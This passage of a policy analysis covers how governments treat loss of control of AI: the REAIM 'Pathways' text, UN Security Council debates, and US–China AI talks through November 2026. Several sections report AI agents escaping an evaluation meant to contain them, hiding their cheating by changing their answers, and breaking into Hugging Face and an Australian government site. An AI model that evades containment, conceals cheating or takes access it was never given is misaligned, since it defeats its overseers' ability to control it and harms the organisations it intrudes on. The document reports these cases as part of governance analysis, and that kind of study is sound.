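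In paragraph 14, on risk assessments before deployment, the states recognise a need to consider risks around "unanticipated, emergent behaviours". This phrase comes closest to describing misalignment, since an agent that adopts a goal nobody gave it is showing a kind of emergent behaviour. But the term is much wider. It also covers a group of drones forming a pattern that no engineer programmed, or a model acquiring a skill that its developers didn't expect but are happy to have. The states don't say whether they are concerned about unintended behaviour in particular or any behaviour that wasn't anticipated.

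In paragraph 25 the states support research with industry and academia on "AI interpretability and robustness". Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. This could help with misalignment, because an investigator who can read a model's internal workings does not have to rely on what the model outputs about itself. The Blueprint had a more modest aim, that personnel should be able to understand and trace a system's outputs. But the states want the new research "to enable AI security and reliability", which an armed force could value without considering deception.

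### Whether this names misalignment of general-purpose AI

A keyword count would wrongly rank Pathways as more explicit than the Bletchley Declaration. Pathways contains five of the nine search terms ("loss of control", "AGI", "superintelligence", "unintended" and "emergent"), and the Declaration contains four.

The states discuss military AI of every kind and treat AGI and superintelligence as things that may arrive later. They never use the terms "general-purpose" or "frontier", whereas NATO allies distinguished frontier models from narrow AI in 2024. The states' list of failures includes loss of control, bias and hostile manipulation, but not misalignment.

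The summits' commitments are voluntary and mostly concern testing and training. Under them, armed forces should involve relevant personnel in developing AI systems, test the systems for defined uses, keep records and report incidents. Governments should consider crisis-communication arrangements to avoid unintended escalation. They could also use these arrangements to warn each other about an escaped AI system, although the stated purpose is narrower. Testing for defined uses has the same merit as the American rule on well-defined uses, but it is similarly hard to apply to models that can do many things.

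The phrase "loss of control" appears in paragraph 1 and "AGI" in paragraph 11, but no sentence connects them. Paragraph 1 does cover loss of control of AGI by implication, since an AGI in an armed force's hands would be "AI in the military domain" and losing control of it would be one of the risks listed. But any broad sentence about military AI covers AGI in this way, so the implication is weak evidence that 45 governments named this specific danger. At Bletchley, states used the vaguer phrase "issues of control" but tied it to alignment with human intent and to the most capable general-purpose models.

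Pathways therefore names loss of control as a risk of military AI, and separately names AGI as a challenge for testing. It doesn't name the misalignment of general-purpose AI. It also doesn't meet the less demanding standard for naming loss of control of general-purpose AI, because the states never write that people must remain able to stop such a system. The Declaration of February 2023 came closer to stating that requirement, though it used none of these terms.

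### Where the new wording came from

The obvious source is GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an expert commission that the Dutch government launched at the Hague summit. The commission's members include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, and the AI researchers Toby Walsh and Yi Zeng. Five commissioners presented the report to the plenary in A Coruña. HCSS (2026), the think tank that serves as the commission's secretariat, treats Pathways' reference to the report as a sign of its direct contribution.

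There is little evidence for the specific wording. In paragraph 4, the states single out three things from the report: responsibility by design (building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start), risk-based governance, and the need for strong oversight and accountability. Neither AGI nor loss of control appears in that list, in HCSS's summary of the report, or in the five core recommendations set out in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). RSIS finds two of the five in Pathways, on applying international law and ethics and on guaranteeing human responsibility in national policy. The states left out the other three, which were a permanent dialogue, a central network of experts and a binding agreement on nuclear decisions.

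Another possible source of the phrase "loss of control" is the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI, which lists the loss of human control as a challenge. The states cite that report in paragraph 3. The commission made a submission to the consultation for the report, so its experts may have influenced the phrase indirectly.

Specialists on military AI were already using the term AGI. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), a review of national views by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, includes it in a list of abbreviations. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the institute, advised on the summit process. The commission is a plausible source for the AGI sentence, but the drafters could have got it from any of several people.

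### The missing nuclear clause

Pathways does not mention nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) traces the promise of human control from the three-power paper of 2022 through the US Declaration to the Blueprint. RSIS (2025) had identified that promise as one of three points in the Blueprint that could help develop norms on military AI. Ermert's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the German site heise online, reports that the commissioner Denise Garcia called in A Coruña for a hard red line against using AI in decisions on nuclear weapons.

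RSIS finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This explains why they would reject the commission's binding agreement, but it explains less well why the milder sentence of 2024 disappeared. France and the United Kingdom had no obvious reason to remove that sentence, since they endorsed Pathways only months after repeating their own pledge at the UN in nearly the same words. Pakistan also endorsed Pathways, but it had abstained on the UN's nuclear resolution and may have been less comfortable with the sentence.

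The drafters may simply have avoided the subject of AI in nuclear command. Pathways lists the two UN resolutions on military AI among recent developments but omits the one on AI in nuclear command, which the General Assembly had adopted two months earlier. Pathways also states that it builds on the Blueprint, so no state has withdrawn the 2024 promise by endorsing the new text.

The phrase "control over the use of force" disappeared as well. Both promises that people would keep control therefore dropped out of the REAIM texts as "loss of control" entered them. In 2026 the states want decision-support systems to "support, not replace" human judgement, and leave the degree of human involvement to depend on the circumstances. Some officials at the summit thought the older formulas obsolete. Ermert reports that Jeroen van der Vlugt, chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said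 the rule that a human must trigger a weapon no longer held even for conventional systems.

### Who endorsed the texts

The number of governments endorsing the summit documents fell sharply in 2026. The legal commentary on the US Declaration gives 57 governments as supporters of the 2023 Call to Action, while Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, said there were more than 60. The 2024 Blueprint had 61, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters that only 35 of the 85 countries attending the A Coruña summit had signed by its close. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and a later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026)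 has 45.

The United States and China are absent from that list. Both endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the Blueprint. The legal commentary confirms that every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, which was not invited, joined in 2023, although Waldersee's report implies that China stayed out of both earlier texts.

Delegates told Waldersee that few countries signed partly because tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of that relationship, made some hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS adds that concern about a possible American annexation of Greenland was straining ties in those weeks. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members that rely heavily on American protection, are also missing from the later list. Their absence fits this explanation, but Finland, Romania and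 Ukraine signed.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to accept them while their adversaries operate without them. According to Afina, some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Her explanation fits the change in the texts, since the Blueprint mostly set out principles, while Pathways proposes named officials, audit trails and certification.

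RSIS rejects the idea that states had moved on to the UN's parallel work on military AI, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions on it. It puts more weight on the summit's delay from 2025, which made the series lose some momentum.

None of the reported reasons for the American and Chinese refusals concerns loss of control or AGI, so the refusals are weak evidence of what either government thinks about those risks. They still reduce the value of the new wording, because the two countries whose companies build the most capable models have not accepted it.

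### Hype and foresight

A critic could object that the summit's sentence on AGI and superintelligence fed AI hype. At the first summit, governments had wanted "myth busting" about military AI. Three years later they put superintelligence into a paragraph on testing, although no armed force has such a system and the states offered no way of preparing for one. Officials struggling to test a targeting program could fairly ask how to act on the sentence. It may also help companies that want generals to believe their products will soon be extremely powerful.

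More ordinary problems were already pressing. Ermert describes a warning from Spain's National Cryptologic Centre that opponents could poison data sets and so produce false intelligence. She also notes that the commission's report lists many AI systems that armed forces already use, including ChatBIT, a Chinese large language model based on Meta's Llama. An armed force can have trouble controlling a general-purpose model of that kind even if no one has built a superintelligence.

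The case for foresight is still stronger. Armed forces take years to buy equipment and then keep it for decades, so a state that waits for a new kind of AI before developing tests for it will be late. The concern about assurance looked less speculative five months after the summit, when OpenAI's models, which weren't superintelligent, broke out of the evaluation meant to contain them.

The hype objection is partly right, because the drafters went straight from today's military software to AGI and skipped the frontier models in between. A sentence requiring armed forces to be able to halt any general-purpose model they use would have been more practical than one about superintelligence, and governments could have endorsed it without agreeing on whether AGI is near.

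## The UN Security Council's debates on AI

Governments had to vote for or endorse the texts in the earlier sections, but a meeting of the UN Security Council needs little more than a member willing to organise it. Five of the Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can veto its decisions. The presidency rotates monthly, and the president usually adds a subject of its own to the calendar. Between July 2023 and September 2026, four presidents chose AI.

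At the latest of these meetings, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Council that people could lose control of advanced AI, but most of the governments they addressed were more guarded.

### The four meetings

The UK convened the first formal meeting and the United States convened the second, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. South Korea and France convened the other two.

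| Meeting | Convener | Briefers | An example of how control came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | UN Secretary-General António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng, later a REAIM commissioner | China didn't want AI to become a "runaway horse" |
| December 2024 | United States | Guterres; the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li | Guterres saw a threat to human control over weapons |
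| September 2025 | South Korea | Guterres; the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, among others | Bengio named misalignment and loss of human control |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Altman, Amodei and Bengio all named loss of control |

The first three meetings were about AI and international peace in general. The fourth was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a possible loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

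France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, was unusually direct about the reason for holding the debate. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that France had acted because of the summer's incidents, in which certain models had slipped out of control and entered technology companies' systems. As he described them, the incidents meet the UN scientific panel's threshold for loss of control, but not the stricter one used by Bengio et al.

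### Experts and company heads

Bengio, who co-chairs that panel, had raised the subject a year earlier. The United Nations press release on the 2025 meeting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, records him naming both misalignment and loss of human control. In 2026 he described real incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he listed three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. He wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to share a system for reporting such incidents.

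He said the agents had escaped containment over the summer and changed their answers to hide their cheating, and that they "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, also reports that the speaker answered people who suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt by saying that independent experts had validated the behaviour. That suspicion is reasonable when a company head is the only witness, but it has less force here because the victim of the intrusion was also in the meeting.

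Altman told the Council that "We could lose control of the future to AI" (quoted in Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026*, 2026). On its own, the sentence is vague and could describe people gradually handing decisions to machines. His practical demand, as Xinhua summarises it, was more exact, that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that the systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe. This demand applies whether or not a weapon is involved, so it meets the lower bar for naming loss of control.

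Amodei warned of misuse, such as terrorists making biological weapons, and of AI capabilities growing faster than developers' ability to control them. He asked for common global standards to test models for "loss of control risks and misuse risks", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Misuse is an easier place to start because governments already agree that terrorists shouldn't have such weapons, while they have no comparable agreement about how much autonomy a model should have.

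According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, argued that the greatest risk was the unequal distribution of AI between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong and weak states, rather than powerful AI itself. His company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted. He also complained that news coverage of another incident had alarmed people needlessly with humanlike descriptions and science-fiction images. Later in the same meeting, Barrot compared AI to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew.

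### The Secretary-General

The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* reports that Guterres warned in December 2024 that AI was outpacing people's ability to govern it and threatening "human control over weapons systems". At the September 2025 meeting, his remarks on human control again concerned the use of force and nuclear weapons. The opening of that meeting's press release says AI could become an existential threat to humanity through "misuse or weaponization", so the threat it describes comes from what people might do with AI.

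In September 2026, days before the General Assembly's session opened, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The term "runaway AI" need not involve a weapon, so it comes much closer to loss of control than his earlier remarks to the Council. But he said it outside the chamber, and he was not among the four briefers on 23 September.

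### What the permanent members said

British Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired the Security Council's first meeting on AI risks in 2023 and spoke broadly about AI's effects on human life. Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reports that the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people. Of the reported remarks by governments, China's phrase "runaway horse" came closest to loss of control. It could mean an AI system that no longer obeys people or an industry growing too fast for regulators, and the phrase alone doesn't show which China meant.

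US Secretary of State Antony Blinken's December 2024 speech also concerned misuse. In the passages quoted in VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, he worried about hackers using AI to make cyberattacks more destructive and repressive governments using it to watch journalists.

The next table gives the permanent members' positions in September 2026.

| State | What it said about safety or control | Loss of control named? | International role it wanted |
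|---|---|---|---|
| France | Development must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks | Yes, in announcing the meeting | Common rules within the UN |
| United Kingdom | Companies are right to warn of disaster; governments must see that frontier models are tested | Only by endorsing others' warnings | A single set of global principles and standards |
| China | Better regulation and emergency response | Not in the reported remarks | Closer cooperation across borders |
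| Russia | Human control over how AI functions, including the ability to deactivate systems | In part, mixed with weapons | Specialised forums that work by consensus |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause | Not in the reported remarks | Sharing best practice, without global regulation |

Of the five permanent members, one clearly named the loss of control of general-purpose AI in 2026, while in 2023 China came closest, with an ambiguous metaphor. Press accounts of the two meetings quote too few of the ten elected members to support a count of the whole Council. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the 2026 meeting covers all five permanent members but leaves out the elected ones.

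France's count of one depends partly on what Barrot told reporters. His reported words in the chamber were less direct, but he spoke of "control" of the risks of advancing AI and made a comparison to a disobedient computer, so there is little doubt that he meant loss of control.

Ed Miliband never used the phrase "loss of control" in the British speech, according to the full text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said the founders of the technology were right to warn that governments can't leave it to them alone to prevent disaster. Those founders had just spent part of their briefings on loss of control, so he endorsed the warning without repeating it. When he turned to what governments should prepare for, the danger he specified was people misusing AI. His proposals to test frontier models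 and give governments more insight into companies would help against either danger. He may have left out loss of control because he wanted a short speech that many governments could agree with. Ignorance is an unlikely reason, since the UK's own AI Security Institute studies frontier models.

Russia opposed the meeting, but its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that reducing the risks depends above all on human control over how AI technologies function. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, his examples included making systems more reliable, limiting the types of target, restricting where and for how long a system operates, and intervening in time to deactivate it. Limits on targets concern weapons, but timely deactivation could equally apply to a software agent in a company's test environment. It also resembles the clause on switching off misbehaving systems in the American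 declaration of 2023. But Repkin thought each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, which would let a state claim to have control without showing anyone that its systems can be stopped.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke about giving equal weight to development and security and steering AI "for the positive, for good", according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He also called for emergency response, which could apply equally to an escaped model or a criminal's cyberattack.

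### Is the Council the right place?

Russia has objected to the Council as a forum for AI from the beginning. In 2023 it questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject, because experts were already dealing with it elsewhere. In 2026 Repkin argued that Western states are overrepresented on the Council and might use it to impose rules that protect their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard properly. He also complained that summits on the responsible military use of AI are closed and leave out most developing countries.

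Repkin proposed instead to divide the subject among existing bodies. The Global Mechanism on information security would handle cyberattacks carried out with AI, and the Geneva experts on autonomous weapons would handle military uses. Earlier that month, those experts had adopted a consensus report with a working definition of the weapons and measures for human control. Repkin's division leaves out AI incidents that are neither military operations nor attacks by someone using AI, such as the one at Hugging Face.

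Russia's objection about representation is fair, but it applies to almost everything the Council does. It is also somewhat inconsistent with Russia's conduct in November, when its procedural objections held up the Geneva forum it prefers.

The United States objected to regulation by any UN body. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council in 2026 that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. He had delivered much the same message at a meeting in September 2025. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving commentary, took it to mean that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. His position still allowed governments to learn from each other.

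The evidence that the American government also doubted the danger is stronger here than in the votes on military AI. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reports that in the week before the meeting Donald Trump called the claim that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. France was then preparing to discuss what one of its diplomats called AI's possible "existential threat". But Trump could reject the claim about extinction without rejecting every kind of loss of control, and he agreed to an incident channel with Xi Jinping in the same week as the Council meeting.

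Some of the reasons supporters gave for the Council's involvement have little to do with loss of control. France argued that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, a worry about misuse. Newsit's *Οι επικεφαλής του AI ενημερώνουν τον ΟΗΕ* (2026) quotes an anonymous European diplomat who said the core question was whether algorithms interacting with one another could one day trigger a war. That is a loss of control, but probably one involving weapons or military decisions. Amodei argued more broadly that both dangers he described were serious enough for the Council, and not just for ministries of economy or technology.

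The strongest support for this case came on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files. Australia and the United States, where OpenAI is based, are close allies and could deal with the incident quietly. If the files had belonged to China or Russia, that government might well have suspected espionage, and the Council routinely deals with disputes of that kind.

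### What the debates produced

None of the accounts of the four meetings reports a resolution, a presidential statement or a follow-up mechanism. According to ABC Color, the four questions on the 2026 agenda included which diplomatic and confidence-building measures could contain the risks, and how to evaluate and verify models as quickly as companies develop them. The briefers suggested possible answers, such as a common definition of an incident and international reporting, but the accounts report no decision by governments on any of them.

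On 31 December 2025, as its two-year term on the Council ended, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI and international security with fellow members Denmark, France and Greece. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes the four as acknowledging significant risks from the "irresponsible use" of AI. This description again concerns how people use AI. The four signatories, all European, made up less than a third of the Council.

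Security Council members have had difficulty agreeing on technology even when the subject is terrorism, although terrorists' use of AI is a far more familiar danger than a model that evades its developers. On 11 September 2026, the members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over its references to particular groups and to new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

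A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and it can bind every UN member. A presidential statement isn't binding, but it represents the Council's position because all fifteen members have to accept its wording. A speech needs only the agreement of the speaker's own government, and a briefer like Altman doesn't represent a government at all. Headlines saying that the Council heard warnings about loss of control are accurate, but they don't mean that the Council shares those warnings. Amodei was repeating a company policy when he promised in the chamber that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary", and this created no obligation to the states listening.

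A new government can also easily drop a position that its predecessor stated only in speeches. The United States convened the Council's December 2024 meeting, where the British ambassador praised American leadership on AI governance (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). Nine months later, a new administration told the Council to stay out of American policy. An agreed text wouldn't have prevented this change, as the American vote against the UN's military AI resolution shows. But other governments could have kept quoting it, as the General Assembly quoted the American and Chinese pledge on nuclear weapons after Biden left office.

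Speakers at the Council can be precise because other states don't have to agree to what they say. Bengio, for example, could distinguish loss of control from misuse without negotiating the wording with Russia or the United States. The REAIM states put the phrase "loss of control" into an agreed document but left its meaning open. The Council's debates are therefore good evidence of what individual speakers believe, but weak evidence of what governments would accept together.

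The same low threshold let France hold the meeting despite Russian and American misgivings. Putting a subject on the agenda is a procedural matter and can't be vetoed, but a substantive resolution would have needed both countries to vote in favour or abstain. A later president could invite the scientific panel back without Russian or American approval. There is no standing arrangement for doing so, so the Council's attention to loss of control depends on which country holds the presidency that month.

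## The US–China talks on AI from 2023 to November 2026

The United States told the Security Council in September 2026 that it wanted no global governance of AI but was willing to deal with other governments directly. That same week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for AI incidents. Talks between the United States and China matter more than most because their companies build the most capable models. The talks are hard to interpret because nearly everything known about them comes from readouts, fact sheets and television interviews.

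### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping first discussed AI at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the American readout, they affirmed that the two governments should hold talks to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. The Chinese readout listed a government dialogue on AI among the agreed outcomes. Neither government specified the risks, though "advanced AI systems" seems to mean the frontier models that the Bletchley Declaration addressed.

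Officials then met once, in Geneva, on 14 May 2024, and the two sides emphasized different things in their readouts. The Americans wrote about approaches to AI safety and risk management, and about keeping AI systems safe, secure and trustworthy. They also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities, backed the UN as the main channel for governing it, and complained about American restrictions on China's AI sector. In their readouts, neither side mentioned systems that escape human control, and misuse was the only specific risk either named.

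No second round followed under Biden, most likely because the Americans wanted to discuss safety separately from chip exports and the Chinese did not accept the separation. To Beijing, a government that blocked China's access to chips and then proposed talks on the dangers of advanced AI might simply want to slow China down. It probably didn't help that diplomats responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese delegation, while the Americans had come to discuss technical risk. Biden and Xi still agreed on their one-sentence Lima statement on nuclear weapons that November, even though the talks between officials had not resumed.

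### The Beijing summit and the Treasury talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch intergovernmental talks on AI governance, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Citing Reuters, the newspaper reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side and that the talks would cover the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models. It described them as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. More than two years had passed since the Geneva meeting.

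Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, had modest expectations for the first meeting and thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model". A shared definition would have settled which systems any later agreement covered, but the passages on AI that the two governments published in September contain none.

The delegations met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent's counterpart was Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and Trump's top trade official, Jamieson Greer, also took part, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). AI was one of several subjects. The Chinese commerce ministry described the meeting as the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, with tariff cuts and new trade and investment councils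 on the agenda, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry confirmed that a first dialogue on AI had taken place under the same mechanism, but gave no details.

Bessent called the talks "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). He had concentrated on setting up the incident channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In May, the announced subject had been AI governance in general. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two meetings, which probably explains some of the new interest in incidents.

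ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump had dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China a competitive advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media had called similar warnings from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "fearmongering" that would benefit the United States. An agreement about incidents suited both sides because it did not require either to accept these fears.

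### The two September texts

The White House released the American version of the agreement in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. The table uses ChinaTechNews's quotations from both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
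| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

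The two versions are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. Governments that write up a meeting separately rarely choose the same phrases, so officials almost certainly negotiated these sentences. This makes them better evidence than most readouts, because both sides can be held to the dialogue and the channel, while neither can be held to the other's account of a conversation.

The most conspicuous difference, "SI" versus "AI", is the least informative. Trump coined the new name after writing on social media that he disliked the word AI. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the State Council kept writing "AI". The same sentences work with either word, so "SI" here means AI. The name is therefore not evidence that the presidents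 set up a dialogue about AI that surpasses humans, though they may have discussed such systems.

The renaming affects the scope, because "SI incidents" could involve any AI, including a driverless car, a targeting program or an agent built on a frontier model. The term therefore covers general-purpose AI, but neither government had to acknowledge that such AI poses any special danger.

The US version used "by November" and China's used "in November". This gave the United States slightly more freedom, because an earlier meeting would have satisfied only the US version.

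Xi was a little more specific in the talks themselves. According to China's readout, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Xi had already used the phrase in that headline at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, where he stressed "the need to ensure that AI is always under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). That speech was about AI in general, including open-source software, cultural diversity and help for poorer countries, so the phrase is unlikely to be only about weapons. But the joint passage doesn't mention misuse or human control, only "risks and benefits".

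When a journalist asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China wanted the UN to be the main channel. China had taken the same position in Geneva. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo also welcomed further exchanges with the United States.

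### What counts as an incident

Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear after the summit which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Some commentators compared it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That comparison makes the AI channel seem better defined than it was, because everyone knew what counted as a nuclear launch.

Bessent has come closest to explaining what the channel is for. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) summarises him as wanting either side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents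 involving "its models". If that summary is fair, the channel he described fits an accident or an escape better than a deliberate attack. A government has no reason to announce an attack it ordered itself, but it might well want to warn a rival about a model that has done something nobody ordered, before the rival draws its own conclusions.

American specialists interviewed by VOA before the November talks had more concrete ideas:

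- Triolo expected one likely trigger to be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, thought the two sides would concentrate on cases that do grave physical or economic damage. His example was a cyberattack that an AI system launches by accident and that forces a hospital to close.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

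Triolo's trigger is much more sensitive than Chan's. It would cover both the Hugging Face intrusion and the agent that got into an Australian government portal, while both might fall short on Chan's test because nothing important stopped working. A low threshold would let officials practise on small cases, but a rival would learn something from every notice about what a company's unreleased models can do and how badly it guards them. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Governments worried about revealing this information will tend to prefer a high threshold, and then the first real use of the channel may come in the middle of a crisis.

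A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Triolo thought both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would probably need some technical staff to handle the reports. Warnings could still come late under a strict reporting rule, because a company may overlook the first signs, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

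Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suspected that the September results were already close to the most the two countries could agree on. He still saw some value in the talks as a way to build confidence. His assessment seems about right, because the two governments agreed on a means of communicating, which required the least of them, and put off deciding what they would have to communicate.

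### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent, the Chinese government and Trump have given differing accounts of what the two leaders agreed on AI.

Bessent's is the one that made headlines. He told the television channel CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. Lawder and Chiacu quote three versions of the promise from that interview, and they are not equivalent:

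1. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
2. AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
3. "No major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

The first version would cover nearly everything an armed force does with AI, down to a drone choosing its target. The second would leave minor actions to machines. Under the third, a general could approve an offensive and then let autonomous weapons fight it for days. The word "involved" is also weak, because it covers someone who glances at a recommendation and presses a button. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which actions count as major.

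The understanding is still wider than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He added that there are still no concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war.

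Both militaries are meanwhile moving towards more autonomy. Liao said the Chinese military wanted AI to speed up its decisions so it could act faster than its adversaries. On 30 September, five days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American AI and drone capabilities (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Under the weaker versions of Bessent's promise, neither effort would have to change much.

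The Shenzhen understanding is weak evidence. According to VOA, it was not in any written statement released after the talks. The White House had not published its own readout when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* covered the meeting, and it did not answer Frudd's request for comment on the agreement. The Lima sentence was in writing, but the Shenzhen promise can be quoted only from a television interview, of which there are three versions.

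The Chinese readout has a different emphasis. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays passages from the state news agency Xinhua in which Xi wanted the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Those passages attribute the point to Xi alone and don't mention armed forces or weapons. An account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which closely follows the Chinese version, says Trump proposed wider cooperation on agriculture, energy and AI, but doesn't report him mentioning control.

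Trump's remarks are the least precise of the three. At a press conference on 20 November, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and added that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd also quotes him telling Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen he had called the technology "almost completely good", said people have to watch "some bad elements", and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". He did not mention military decisions or systems that escape control in any of these remarks. But he was more favourable to joint safety rules than in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

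The accounts could be reconciled if the presidents discussed safety in general terms, and Bessent later singled out the military part while the Chinese government singled out Xi's usual formula. But then nobody outside the room can tell whether Xi accepted Bessent's wording or Trump accepted Xi's.

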